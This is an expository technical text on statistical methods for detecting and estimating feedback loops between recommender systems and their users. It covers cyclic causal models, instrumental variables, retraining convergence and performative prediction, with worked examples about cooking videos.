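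Econometricians use two conditions to decide whether a linear equation in a loop is identifiable from instruments. The first, the *order condition*, requires the equation to exclude at least as many outside variables as it has loop variables on its right-hand side. The preference equation has one loop variable on the right, exposure, and excludes one outside variable, Z, so it passes. The exposure equation has preference on the right but excludes no outside variable, so it fails until the analyst adds an excluded variable, such as the cooking lessons, to the model.

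Passing the count is not enough. The *rank condition* requires the instruments to move the loop variables in genuinely different ways. Suppose preference depends on both feed videos F and notifications N:

P = a₁F + a₂N + U_P

One push raises F by 2 and N by 1, and preference rises by 0.5. A second push raises F by 4 and N by 2, and preference rises by 1. There are two instruments for two variables, but the second push only doubles the effects of the first, so the results fit a₁ = 0.25 and a₂ = 0, or a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.5, or many other pairs. If the second push instead raised F by 1 and N by 2, and preference rose by 0.4, the only solution would be a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 0.1.

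Platforms can easily run into this problem, because ten experiments that all work by raising the same ranking score will probably change the feed and the notifications in similar proportions. The experiments would count as ten instruments under the order condition, but they might provide little more information than one.

### Combining several experiments

Larger loops need more experiments, and hidden common causes are likely. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, study linear models whose noise terms may be correlated in any way, which allows for hidden common causes. In each experiment, the researcher sets some variables at random, cutting them off from their usual causes, and observes the rest after the system settles. Hyttinen and colleagues assume that the system settles under every possible experiment, though they note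 that a weaker assumption would be enough.

Their identification result depends on a *pair condition*, which *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012) also uses. This condition requires that, for every ordered pair of variables, some experiment sets the first while leaving the second free to respond. If the condition holds, the experiments identify the whole model. If it fails for any pair, there are two different models that the experiments cannot distinguish.

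The number of experiments needed grows slowly with the number of variables. Four experiments are enough for six variables, and ten well-chosen experiments can cover 252. Four experiments form six different pairs, so the researcher can set each variable in a different pair. For any two variables, each is then set in at least one experiment where the other is not.

For preference and exposure, the condition requires one experiment that sets exposure and another that sets preference. A platform can set exposure, which gives *a*, but no experimenter can set a person's preference. Without that second experiment, *b* remains unidentified, because exposure and preference may share a hidden cause. *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines, 2010) presents an earlier algorithm that also accepts "soft" interventions, such as the cooking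 lessons, which influence a variable without cutting it off from its causes.

Equilibrium data do not show how fast a variable adjusts, so Hyttinen and colleagues use a standard form of the model in which no variable directly affects itself.

Sometimes nobody designed an experiment, but outside conditions changed in ways that resemble one. Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues (2015), in *backShift*, use data from several settings, such as different months, in which outside shocks to the variables have different variances. The analyst does not need to know which variables the shocks hit or how large they were. The method needs three assumptions:

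- The data come from a linear loop at equilibrium, and the product of the coefficients round any cycle is smaller than 1 in size.
- The coefficients and the ordinary noise are the same in every setting, and the shocks are uncorrelated with that noise.
- Shocks to different variables are uncorrelated with each other.

The ordinary noise, including any hidden common causes, contributes equally in every setting, so it disappears when the analyst subtracts one setting's covariance matrix from another's. What remains comes only from the changed shocks. Suppose the variance of preference changes by p between two months, the variance of exposure by r, and their covariance by q. For the running example, the third assumption then implies

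(1 + ab)q = bp + ar

If only the variance of the shocks to exposure changes, rising by 1, then p = 0.39, q = 0.98 and r = 2.44. The values a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 satisfy the equation, but so do many other pairs, because two settings give only one equation in two unknowns. The analyst therefore needs a third setting in which the relative sizes of the shocks are different. Even then there are two solutions, the true one and the reversed model from the previous section, whose loop gain of 2.78 violates the first assumption.

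Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that three settings are enough unless the variances of the shocks to two variables change in the same proportion across the settings. In simulations with ten settings and no hidden variables, their method recovered the correct graph from 1,000 observations per setting. Adding hidden variables produced two false arrows, which disappeared when the shocks were stronger. When all the settings were identical, the method failed completely, as the theory predicts.

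They also applied the method to three stock indices between 2000 and 2012. Without any information about the causes of the crashes, it attributed the largest shocks in 2001 to American technology shares, in 2008 to American shares generally, and in August 2011 to German shares. This is encouraging, though nobody knows the true coefficients for these markets.

December is a poor setting for estimating a and b on a platform. People bake more that month, but creators also post more baking videos, so the shocks to preference and exposure are correlated. If the platform updates its ranking algorithm between months, b also changes. With enough settings, an analyst can detect some of these violations, because no choice of a and b will satisfy all the equations.

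### What equilibrium data cannot determine

*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) examines these limits in a more general setting. An *equilibrium causal game* combines a game in which each player responds to the others, the cyclic SCM that describes the equilibrium they reach, and the sensors through which an analyst observes the players. The players could be a viewer choosing what to watch and a platform choosing what to show. An intervention changes some part of the game, such as a player's goal, and the analyst then solves for the new equilibrium.

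In a linear game, the effect of an outside input is its direct effect multiplied by the feedback from the whole loop. In the running example, this effect is ac/(1 − ab). An analyst can identify such an effect through a valid adjustment or sufficient instruments, even if other coefficients in the loop remain unknown. In one of the paper's examples, adding an instrument recovered, to within 0.0003, an effect that the data could not otherwise determine.

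Without outside variation, the data may not determine even the sign of an effect. Dadgostari and Nazemi construct two stable models in which three variables all affect one another and the noise is normally distributed. The models have the same covariance matrix, so no amount of passive data can distinguish them. Yet raising the first variable by one unit raises the second by 0.218 in one model and lowers it by 1.352 in the other.

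The running example without its push has the same problem. If the analyst does not know the noise variances, a stable loop with any direct effect a between −0.80 and 0.80 fits the log. For example, a = −0.5 with b = 1.22 produces the same distribution as a = 0.4 with b = 0.9. Non-normal noise would reduce the ambiguity, as the previous section explained. So would knowing that the two effects are equal, which is plausible in some games but not for a person and a recommender.

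A second problem arises when the analyst does not know how the measurements relate to the variables of interest. For example, platforms record clicks rather than preferences. Suppose clicks equal preference plus h times exposure, because people click more on whatever fills the screen. If the analyst uses clicks in place of preference, the instrumental ratio gives a + h, which does not separate the effect of exposure on preference (a) from its direct effect on clicks (h).

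Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that pushes cannot resolve this if both the sensors and the arrows between the variables are unknown, even if the experimenter can push every variable by a known amount. Experiments that fix a variable, so that it stops responding to the others, can supply the missing information. With d variables, fixing all but one, one at a time, is enough if the remaining variable directly affects all the others. Otherwise the experimenter has to fix all d. Knowing the arrows in advance can reduce the number. For example, if they form a one-way loop through three variables, such as preference, watching and exposure, fixing one is enough.

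For preference and exposure, this seems to mean that fixing exposure would be enough, since preference directly affects exposure. But the proof also requires the experimenter to know how the sensors respond to each variable, and the paper's method for learning this involves shifting every variable by a known amount. Nobody knows how to shift a person's liking for cooking by an exact amount, so in practice the platform needs a measure of preference that does not depend on exposure, such as what users choose from a fixed set of options.

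### Using the timing of the platform's own actions

Regulators and academics usually cannot run experiments on a platform. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that they may still be able to estimate how its actions affect what users consume, provided they have records over time. Their model is

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

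Here x_t is what a user consumes in week t, u_t is what the platform recommends, and ξ_t is an outside shock to consumption, such as a news event. The function g is the effect to be estimated. The platform's rule contains no randomness, so adjusting for everything it responds to would leave no variation in the recommendations to compare. Krauth and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on randomness in the recommendations, whereas Cheng and colleagues rely on randomness in users' lives.

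A platform recommends 0.6 cooking videos for each hour of cooking a user watched that week, plus 0.3 times the number it recommended the week before. Ann and Ben both start with no recommendations. In week 1, Ann watches no cooking, while Ben watches 10 hours because he is ill at home. In week 2, both watch 5 hours. Ann gets 3 recommendations that week and Ben gets 4.8, because the platform adds 0.3 times the 6 it gave him in week 1. If g adds 0.4 hours of watching per recommendation, Ben will watch 0.72 hours more than Ann in week 3 on average. Dividing 0.72 by the difference of 1.8 recommendations recovers the effect of 0.4 hours per recommendation.

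The comparison needs two shocks, one to make the users differ in week 1 and another to make them match in week 2. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two consecutive periods are enough if they can take any value and the platform responds strongly enough to consumption. One shock is not enough in general, but it can be in a linear model if the analyst observes a longer history and the platform's responses meet a rank condition like the one for instrumental variables. If the platform responded only to the current week, Ann and Ben would get identical recommendations in week 2, and there would be nothing to compare.

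The most doubtful assumption is that the past matters only through the previous period. Suppose each hour Ben watched in week 1 directly adds 0.05 hours in week 3, perhaps because he has bought a stand mixer. He will then watch 1.22 hours more than Ann, and the estimate will be 0.68 instead of 0.4. Shocks that last several weeks, such as a baking craze, cause a similar error. The researchers suggest including lasting interests and habits in x_t, but an outside investigator may have no measure of them.

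The researchers tested one estimator on a simulated recommender with 1,000 items, 2,000 users and four topics. A user rated an item one point higher if its topic had appeared in their last three recommendations. They estimated the rating one user would give if the system recommended a particular topic. For a recommender that kept updating, the estimate was 4.74 and the true value was about 4.76. The estimate was less accurate for a version that had stopped updating.

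These estimates adjusted for only one past period, although the simulated user's memory lasted for three. Adjusting for all three would have been correct in principle, but the estimator was undefined because the 751 time steps did not contain every combination of ratings and topics. An analyst with a short record may therefore do better with a slightly wrong model. Even with unlimited data, the method estimates an effect on consumption rather than preference.

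### Testing whether there is a loop

Before estimating how strong a feedback loop is, a developer may want to know whether one exists. A large platform can have hundreds of models that feed into one another, and no engineer knows every path by which a prediction might affect later predictions.

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposed adding a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. The developer then regresses the next period's predictions on these numbers. Because the numbers are random, they can be related to later predictions only if the earlier predictions affected something that the model later took as input. The numbers are an instrument like Z, except that each one lasts for one period.

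In the running example, adding one unit to a user's exposure for one round raises preference by 0.4 in the next round, which raises exposure by 0.36. The regression therefore estimates the loop gain ab without any measurement of preference. It cannot separate a from b, and it would produce the same estimate if the system had changed only what people click on.

The precision of the estimate depends on how large the added noise is compared with the natural variation in predictions. If predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100,000 users give a standard error of 0.03, small enough to detect a gain of 0.36 easily. Subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's explains makes the estimate more precise. If that part accounts for 90 percent of the variation, the standard error falls to 0.01. Wager and colleagues also extended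 the method to feedback that is nonlinear or has jumps.

Their pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine, but they simulated the feedback by altering about 50,000 historical records according to half a dozen rules. The method recovered the approximate shape of this simulated feedback, which does not show that the search engine had any real feedback.

The method can also miss a feedback loop that runs through retraining. In their linear analysis, Wager and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed and ask whether its predictions change its own inputs. When a platform retrains one model on millions of users, the random numbers added for different users largely cancel out, so they barely affect the new weights. Measuring this feedback requires comparing successive retrained models, as the next section describes.

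*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that developers can run before they train or deploy a model. They randomly assign each person one of two predictions, act on it, and compare the two groups' outcomes with a standard statistical test. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the prediction affects the outcome.

They also derive how many people each group needs. If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, and s is the sum of the two, the number at the usual 5 percent significance level is

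N = 3.84 × (2s − s²)/(2(α₀ − α₁)²)

In the earlier chess example, a recommendation raises the overall chance of watching from 27.5 to 37.5 percent, which gives N = 169. With this sample size, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes roughly 340 people per group. For a rise of one percentage point, the formula gives an N of about 15,500. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the set of effects too small to detect with a given budget a *region of indistinguishability*. A negative result from a small trial may mean only that the true effect lies in this region.

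The test compares averages, so it assumes that the prediction affects everyone roughly the same way. If a chess recommendation made chess fans 5 percentage points more likely to watch and an equal number of other people 5 percentage points less likely, the averages would be equal and the test would detect no effect. In some settings, assigning predictions at random would also be unacceptable. The researchers discuss palliative care, where a random prediction could deny someone treatment that would have saved their life.

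The 2014 method detects the effect of one prediction on the next through the whole loop, while the 2026 test detects only the effect of a prediction on an outcome. A deployment feedback loop also requires that the outcomes enter the data used for later updates, which a developer can usually check by inspecting the training pipeline.

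## Performative prediction compared with cyclic causal models

The methods in the previous sections start from the causes inside a feedback loop, whereas *performative prediction* starts from the deployed model and describes how the data change when that model changes. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as in the earlier example of predicted watch times.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts change the activity they predict. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the actual share depends continuously on the forecast. A graph of the actual share against the forecast, both from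 0 to 1, starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast is correct.

### The distribution map, stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning to machine-learning models. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and Z for a data point, usually a person's features X together with an outcome Y. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of Z that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on one data point, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

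PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining instead fits the next model to data from the current one:

θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, so that θ = G(θ). It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data from its own deployment. A stable model is not necessarily optimal. It has the lowest loss of any model on the data from its own deployment, but another model might have an even lower loss on the data from that other model's deployment.

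A developer can check for performative stability by collecting new data, refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. Optimality is much harder to check, since it depends on data that would exist only if the developer deployed other models.

"Stable" means something different here than in earlier sections. A performatively stable model is an equilibrium of retraining, but retraining may still move away from it after a small disturbance.

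### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting point if

εβ/γ < 1

- **ε, the sensitivity,** limits how strongly the model affects the data. If the parameters of two models are one unit apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε apart. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
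- **β, the smoothness,** limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when the data point or θ moves by one unit.
- **γ, the strong convexity,** is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point.

If two current models have parameters one unit apart, their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average losses at any given θ differ by at most εβ. Because the curvature is at least γ, the parameters that minimize the two average losses are at most εβ/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper bound on the size of the loop gain for retraining.

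The theorem fails if any of its assumptions is dropped. One of the paper's counterexamples can be read as a traffic forecast, in which a service predicts the probability θ that a road will be jammed. Every driver avoids the road if the forecast is at least 1/2, so it stays clear, and takes it otherwise, so it jams. Under squared loss, retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no forecast is performatively stable. The forecast 1/2 is still optimal, though its loss is 0.25. In another counterexample, the loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1, although the model θ = 0 is performatively stable.

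Because ε, β and γ describe the worst case, a particular loop may converge even if the ratio is above 1. More seriously, many real decisions use thresholds. If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 20 percent, D(θ) jumps when a prediction crosses that threshold, so no finite ε exists. Farina and Perdomo consider the smoothness assumption false in many applications for this reason (*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, 2026).

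Where the assumptions do hold, Perdomo and colleagues show that the parameters of stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If the model has little influence on the data, a developer who finds a stable model therefore loses little by not searching for the optimal one. That search can be difficult because the performative risk may have several local minima even when the ordinary loss has only one.

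### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Let X be +1 for users who have watched cooking videos before and −1 for everyone else, with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if the user clicks on a new cooking video. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The model predicts a click with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. μ measures how much the two groups differ without the model, and ε measures how much the prediction adds. In this example, both are 0.2.

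Retraining fits θ to the current difference between the groups, so the next θ is μ + εθ. Starting from 0, the models are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and they approach μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. (In this example β and γ are both 2, so the ratio εβ/γ is 0.2, exactly the factor by which the distance shrinks.) The performative risk is

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| | Stable model, θ = 0.25 | Optimal model, θ = 0.333 |
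|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click, past cooking viewers | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual chance, past cooking viewers | 75% | 76.7% |
| Predicted chance of a click, other users | 25% | 16.7% |
| Actual chance, other users | 25% | 23.3% |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's probabilities are wrong by 6.7 percentage points, but its loss is lower than the stable model's because it makes users easier to predict. Squared loss is the sum of the outcome's variance and the squared error in the predicted probability. Under the stable model, the variance is 0.1875 and the squared error is zero. Under the optimal model, the squared error is 0.0044, but the exaggerated predictions push the actual click rates further from 50 percent, which reduces the variance to 0.1789.

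Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, and distinguish it from *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are. On data from the stable model, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so a developer who tested both on existing logs would reject the optimal one. But deploying the optimal model changes the data and reduces its loss by 0.0111, to below the stable model's.

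When the outcomes are users' choices, a low performative risk may not be a good result. Without any model, 70 percent of past cooking viewers and 30 percent of the others would click. The optimal model moves these rates further apart, to 76.7 and 23.3 percent, and the loss function doesn't measure whether anyone is better off. A platform that minimised performative risk would tend to make people behave more like typical members of the categories it had put them in.

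Ordinary retraining does not steer in this way. If the platform deployed the optimal model and then resumed retraining, θ would fall to 0.267, then to 0.253, and return to 0.25. To steer, a developer must compare models on the data each one produces, which an A/B test of two recommenders can do.

### Writing the framework as a cyclic causal model

Perdomo and colleagues take the first step of the translation by noting that D(θ) is the distribution of the data under do(θ) in some underlying causal graph. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) writes out such a graph. The prediction depends on the features X and the parameters Θ. The outcome depends on X and, if the system is switched on, also on the prediction. Θ has no equation because the developer sets it from outside at the start of each round. Within a round, the graph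 has no cycle. The paper also writes the performative risk and performative stability in terms of do(Θ = θ).

The remaining steps are not theorems from these papers, but they follow from the definitions. Retraining supplies the missing equation for Θ. If Q is the distribution of the platform's data, the whole loop is

Q = D(Θ)

Θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on Q

This is a cyclic SCM with two variables. A performatively stable model solves both equations, so there is exactly one such model when the loop is uniquely solvable. The intervention do(Θ = θ) deletes the second equation and leaves Q = D(θ). A performatively optimal model is the constant θ with the lowest loss on the data resulting from this intervention. It does not have to satisfy the deleted equation, and in the coin example it doesn't. A developer who wanted to keep an optimal model would have to stop retraining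 it.

Q describes all users at once, so this is a population-level model, and a model of a single user could not include the retraining equation.

The running example fits this scheme after a small change. Suppose the push is switched off, and the platform predicts each user's preference from their features as f(X) and sets exposure to E = bf(X) + U_E. Let s(X) be the average of U_P among users with features X. Their average preference is then abf(X) + s(X). If the platform could observe preferences, least-squares retraining would set the next prediction equal to this average. Each retraining would change the predictions by ab = 0.36 times the previous change, and they would settle at s(X)/(1 − ab), which includes both the direct effect and the feedback.

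In this version the stable model is also optimal. The prediction shifts the average preference without changing the variance, so steering preferences cannot make them easier to predict. With yes-or-no outcomes, such as clicks, the variance depends on the average, which is why the stable and optimal models differ in the coin example.

D(θ) also leaves out how users respond to their feeds and to one another under a fixed model, a process that may go on for weeks. D(θ) is a single distribution only if this process always settles to the same distribution. Perdomo and colleagues also require the map from models to distributions to stay fixed over time, so that deploying the same model in two different years produces the same data. If a year of cooking videos has changed what people like, redeploying last year's model won't reproduce last year's data. The basic framework therefore rules out lasting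 preference shifts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions that relax this requirement, including one by Brown and colleagues in which the population adapts gradually and the developer cares about the distribution it eventually reaches.

### Retraining when the model's influence is strong

Perdomo and colleagues guarantee convergence only if the model has a weak influence on the data. Hardt drops this restriction for models in which the average outcome is

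αf*(X) + βf(X)

Here f is the deployed predictor and f* is a *stable signal*, such as a video's quality, that does not depend on the model. The coefficient α is positive, and β now measures feedback and has nothing to do with the smoothness constant above. The developer minimises the squared error plus a penalty δf(X)², which discourages large predictions. For each X the best prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so

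f_next = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ)

Deployment may also change how often each kind of video appears in the log. This does not affect the update as long as every kind keeps appearing, because the minimisation is separate for each X. The chess videos in the first section did not meet this condition, because they vanished from the feed in the second week.

The predictions converge to αf*/(1 + δ − β) from any starting point if and only if |β| < 1 + δ, because each round multiplies their distance from that value by β/(1 + δ). Take β = 1.5 and αf* = 1, starting from 0. Without a penalty (δ = 0), the predictions are 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and keep growing without limit. With δ = 1, they are 0.5, 0.875 and 1.16, and approach 2. Developers normally add such penalties to prevent overfitting, but here the penalty controls the feedback.

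The resulting predictions are inaccurate. When the prediction is 2, the average outcome is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, so the platform predicts half of the true watch time. But the limit is always a positive multiple of f*, so the videos end up in the right order. If only the order matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that this recovers the order for positive feedback of any strength, unless the first model is the exact opposite of the signal.

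Hardt concludes that with repeated retraining, a model's predictions converge to quality even when quality matters much less than the model's own influence. For example, if display ranking accounts for 90 percent of a click and quality for 10 percent, convergence is slow because each round of retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

This conclusion depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Hardt also analyses feedback that varies with X. Without a penalty, the limit in that case is the signal divided by 1 − β(X). Suppose a plain but useful video has a signal of 1.2 and a β of 0.4, and a flashy one has a signal of 1 and a β of 0.6. Retraining settles at 2.0 for the useful video and 2.5 for the flashy one, so the worse video ranks first. Flashy videos probably gain more from a prominent position, so a real platform could easily have this problem.

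The same mathematics describes language models that train partly on their own output. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human distribution by λ. At λ = 0.5, four rounds remove over 90 percent of the initial distance. Keeping all the old data makes convergence much slower. If the initial pool is the size of one round's additions and half of every addition is human text, removing 90 percent of the distance takes more than 120 rounds. Both results assume that human writing does not change in response to the models.

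### When the signal moves

As the first section mentioned, three successive models are enough to calculate β. For example, let β = 0.4, δ = 0 and αf* = 1. If the first model is 0, the next three are 1, 1.4 and 1.56. The changes between these three are 0.4 and 0.16, and dividing the second by the first gives β = 0.4. (With a penalty, β is this ratio times 1 + δ.) The signal αf* is then 1.4 − 0.4 × 1 = 1, and the stable prediction is 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67. The developer could deploy that model without waiting for retraining to reach it.

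If the signal instead drifts to 1.1 in the second round, the models are 0, 1 and 1.5, and the estimate of β becomes 0.5. If it then stays at 1.1, the next model is 1.7, and the models 1, 1.5 and 1.7 give the correct 0.4 again. A single jump therefore affects only the estimates that span it. Steady drift is worse because it affects every estimate. If the signal rises by 0.1 in every round, the estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.73, and they approach 1 however weak the feedback is.

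A slow preference shift would also move the signal, and it would do so because of the model. To see the effect, add a slowly changing component of taste, h, to a constant signal of 1:

f_{t+1} = 1 + h_t + 0.4f_t

h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.1(0.2f_t − h_t)

In each round, h closes a tenth of the gap between itself and 0.2 times the prediction. Both variables start at 0. The first three models are 0, 1 and 1.4, which give β = 0.4 and a predicted resting point of 1.67. But the loop settles at 2.5, because h, the slow component, eventually adds another 0.2 to the feedback. The early estimate includes the quick response, such as extra clicks on prominent videos, but misses the slow response, which might reflect a change in taste.

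The estimates from the next two models, 0.45 and 0.54, give some warning. However, the estimates would rise in much the same way if cooking were simply becoming more fashionable, so we cannot tell from a sequence of retrained models whether the platform caused the change.

The assumption that no model can influence the signal seems reasonable for a video's sound quality or a product's durability. It is much less plausible for a user's interest in cooking, because whether recommenders change such interests is the question in dispute, and assuming a stable signal settles most of that question in advance.

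Hardt allows the signal and the feedback to vary over time. If the feedback always stays below 1 + δ by some fixed margin, the effect of the initial model still dies away. The predictions converge if the signal and feedback converge, and they repeat if both repeat, for example over a weekly cycle. Other recent work separates changes that the model causes from changes with outside causes, and redefines stability and optimality as moving targets for the developer to track. However, showing that retraining can track a moving target doesn't identify what caused the target to change.

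### Predicting the effect of an undeployed model

Developers want to know a model's effects before releasing it. Boeken and colleagues define the *deployment effect* as the change in the average outcome caused by switching a system on, and the *retraining effect* as the change caused by replacing its parameters. They prove that features and outcomes logged under a single model, or with the system off, do not identify these effects without further assumptions.

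Their solution is to measure the actions through which predictions affect outcomes. In a hospital, one doctor could see a patient's risk score and record the treatment they would choose, while a second doctor, who has not seen the score, treats the patient. The analyst then estimates how similar patients fared under each treatment and averages these outcomes, weighted by how often the first doctor chose each treatment. The records must include similar patients who received those treatments, and must also record anything else that influences both treatment and outcome.

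For a recommender, the action is choosing what to show users, and the platform can compute the feed a new model would produce without showing it to anyone. But Boeken and colleagues assume that predictions leave users' features unchanged. A recommender's features include watch history, which starts to change as soon as the new feed goes live. The method is therefore likely to be more reliable for the first round than for the tenth.

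Their work also shows that accurate predictions can be the wrong goal. Suppose a platform predicts which users will drift into extreme dieting videos and intervenes to prevent it. If this works, users with high predicted risk turn out fine, and a model retrained on their data will wrongly predict that such users are at low risk. In a simulation by Boeken and colleagues, switching on an alarm system of this kind cut bad outcomes from about half of all cases to about 1 in 33. They estimated that switching to a naively retrained model would raise the rate by 47 percentage points. Their corrected method estimates the risk people would face without the system.

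Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, treat the prediction itself as the cause. They fit a second model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the first model's prediction, which the log must therefore contain. If the first model is deterministic, the features completely determine its prediction, so in general the data cannot separate their effects. The researchers find three conditions that can:

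- **Random predictions.** If users with the same features receive different predictions, comparing them gives the effect. This identifies outcomes only for predictions that the old model had some chance of making.
- **A model more complicated than the world.** Suppose the outcome is 2x + 0.4ŷ, where x is a feature and the prediction ŷ is x² + x. The outcome is then 2.4x + 0.4x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of x is a straight line, the x² term must come from the prediction, which gives 0.4. If the prediction were simply x, the outcome would be 2.4x and nobody could divide the 2.4 between the two effects.
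- **Discrete predictions.** If the model labels everyone above some score as high risk, a jump in outcomes at that score shows the effect of the label. Extending the estimate to people far from the threshold requires the effects of the features and the label simply to add up.

The second condition is the hardest for a platform to justify, because it cannot use its logs to rule out an x² term in the direct effect itself. In simulations based on census data, including the prediction as a feature made forecasts for a new model worse when none of the conditions held and better when one did. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend the method mainly for small model updates, because forecasts for larger updates depend more on the assumptions.

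### Uncertainty across rounds

Even if retraining converges, each model comes from a finite sample, and its errors affect the data for the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence regions that account for this. For a single parameter and a loop gain of g, the variance after each round is

V_{t+1} = g²V_t + Σ

where Σ is the sampling variance from the current round alone. If Σ stays constant, V approaches Σ/(1 − g²). At the running example's gain of 0.36, this is only 15 percent larger than Σ. At a gain of 0.9 it is more than five times as large, so a confidence interval that ignored earlier rounds would be less than half as wide as it should be.

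Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market where higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers. When feedback was strong, 95 percent intervals from a single round of fitting contained the stable model only 4.43 percent of the time, although they were accurate for the model they were designed to estimate. After 20 rounds, intervals that ignored errors carried over from earlier rounds contained their target 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 94.7 percent for the full method.

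Another experiment tested a router that learns whether to send each question to the fast or slow mode of a small language model. The router made five attempts at each question and trained on whichever mode produced the best answer. An interval from a single round contained the stable router 84.9 percent of the time. Inherited errors made almost no difference because the feedback was weak. If the developer does not know how the data respond to the model, the method requires deploying slightly altered versions of the model to find out.

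### Finding stable models when feedback is strong

If εβ/γ exceeds 1, retraining may not find a stable model even if one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above this threshold, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. This is true even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. The result concerns the worst case in models with many parameters, and a loop with two variables is still easy to solve.

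The difficulty disappears if the developer can randomise between models. A *performatively stable mixture* is a set of models with probabilities, such that no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture produces. In the traffic example, which has no stable forecast, the service could toss a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 49 and 50 percent. The road would jam on half the days. The average loss would be 0.255, and no single forecast could have an average loss below 0.25 on the same days.

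*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that many ordinary learning algorithms find such mixtures for any distribution map. The algorithm only needs to have *no regret*, meaning that its average loss eventually matches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But finding such a mixture can take a great many deployments, and a large platform may release only a few dozen models a year.

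Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the acceptable gap in loss. Halving τ then adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. They also prove that no method can do much better when τ is small. Because the number of deployments grows with d, their method could be practical for a ranking formula with ten adjustable weights but hardly for a neural network with a billion. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model.

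A stable mixture has no direct counterpart in the cyclic SCM above. The traffic loop has no solution, and the mixture satisfies a weaker condition that concerns only average losses. A platform that used such a mixture would also show different feeds, by chance, to users with identical histories.

### Choosing between the frameworks

Performative prediction is the better tool for deciding whether to keep retraining and how often, and for predicting whether the process will settle. It does not need to model why users respond as they do, but this is a weakness when the question is about the users themselves.

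Suppose that a higher prediction for cooking videos increases clicks by the same amount on two platforms, on one because exposure makes people like cooking more, and on the other because people click on whatever is at the top of the page. If the logged data respond to predictions identically, the two platforms have the same distribution map, stable model and optimal model. A cyclic SCM with separate equations for preference and clicks gives different answers for the two platforms about what users would choose from a neutral menu, but estimating it requires a measure of preference.

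| | Performative prediction | Cyclic causal models |
|---|---|---|
| **What they represent** | The deployed model, and the population's data as a function of it | Each variable in the loop and its direct causes, for one user or a population |
| **Possible interventions** | Deploying a different model | Setting any variable, such as exposure, or replacing any equation |
| **Main assumptions** | In the basic version, the same model always produces the same data. Convergence also needs weak, smooth influence, or a penalty and a stable signal | The graph is right, and the equations have one solution before and after the intervention. Equilibrium predictions also need the loop to settle |
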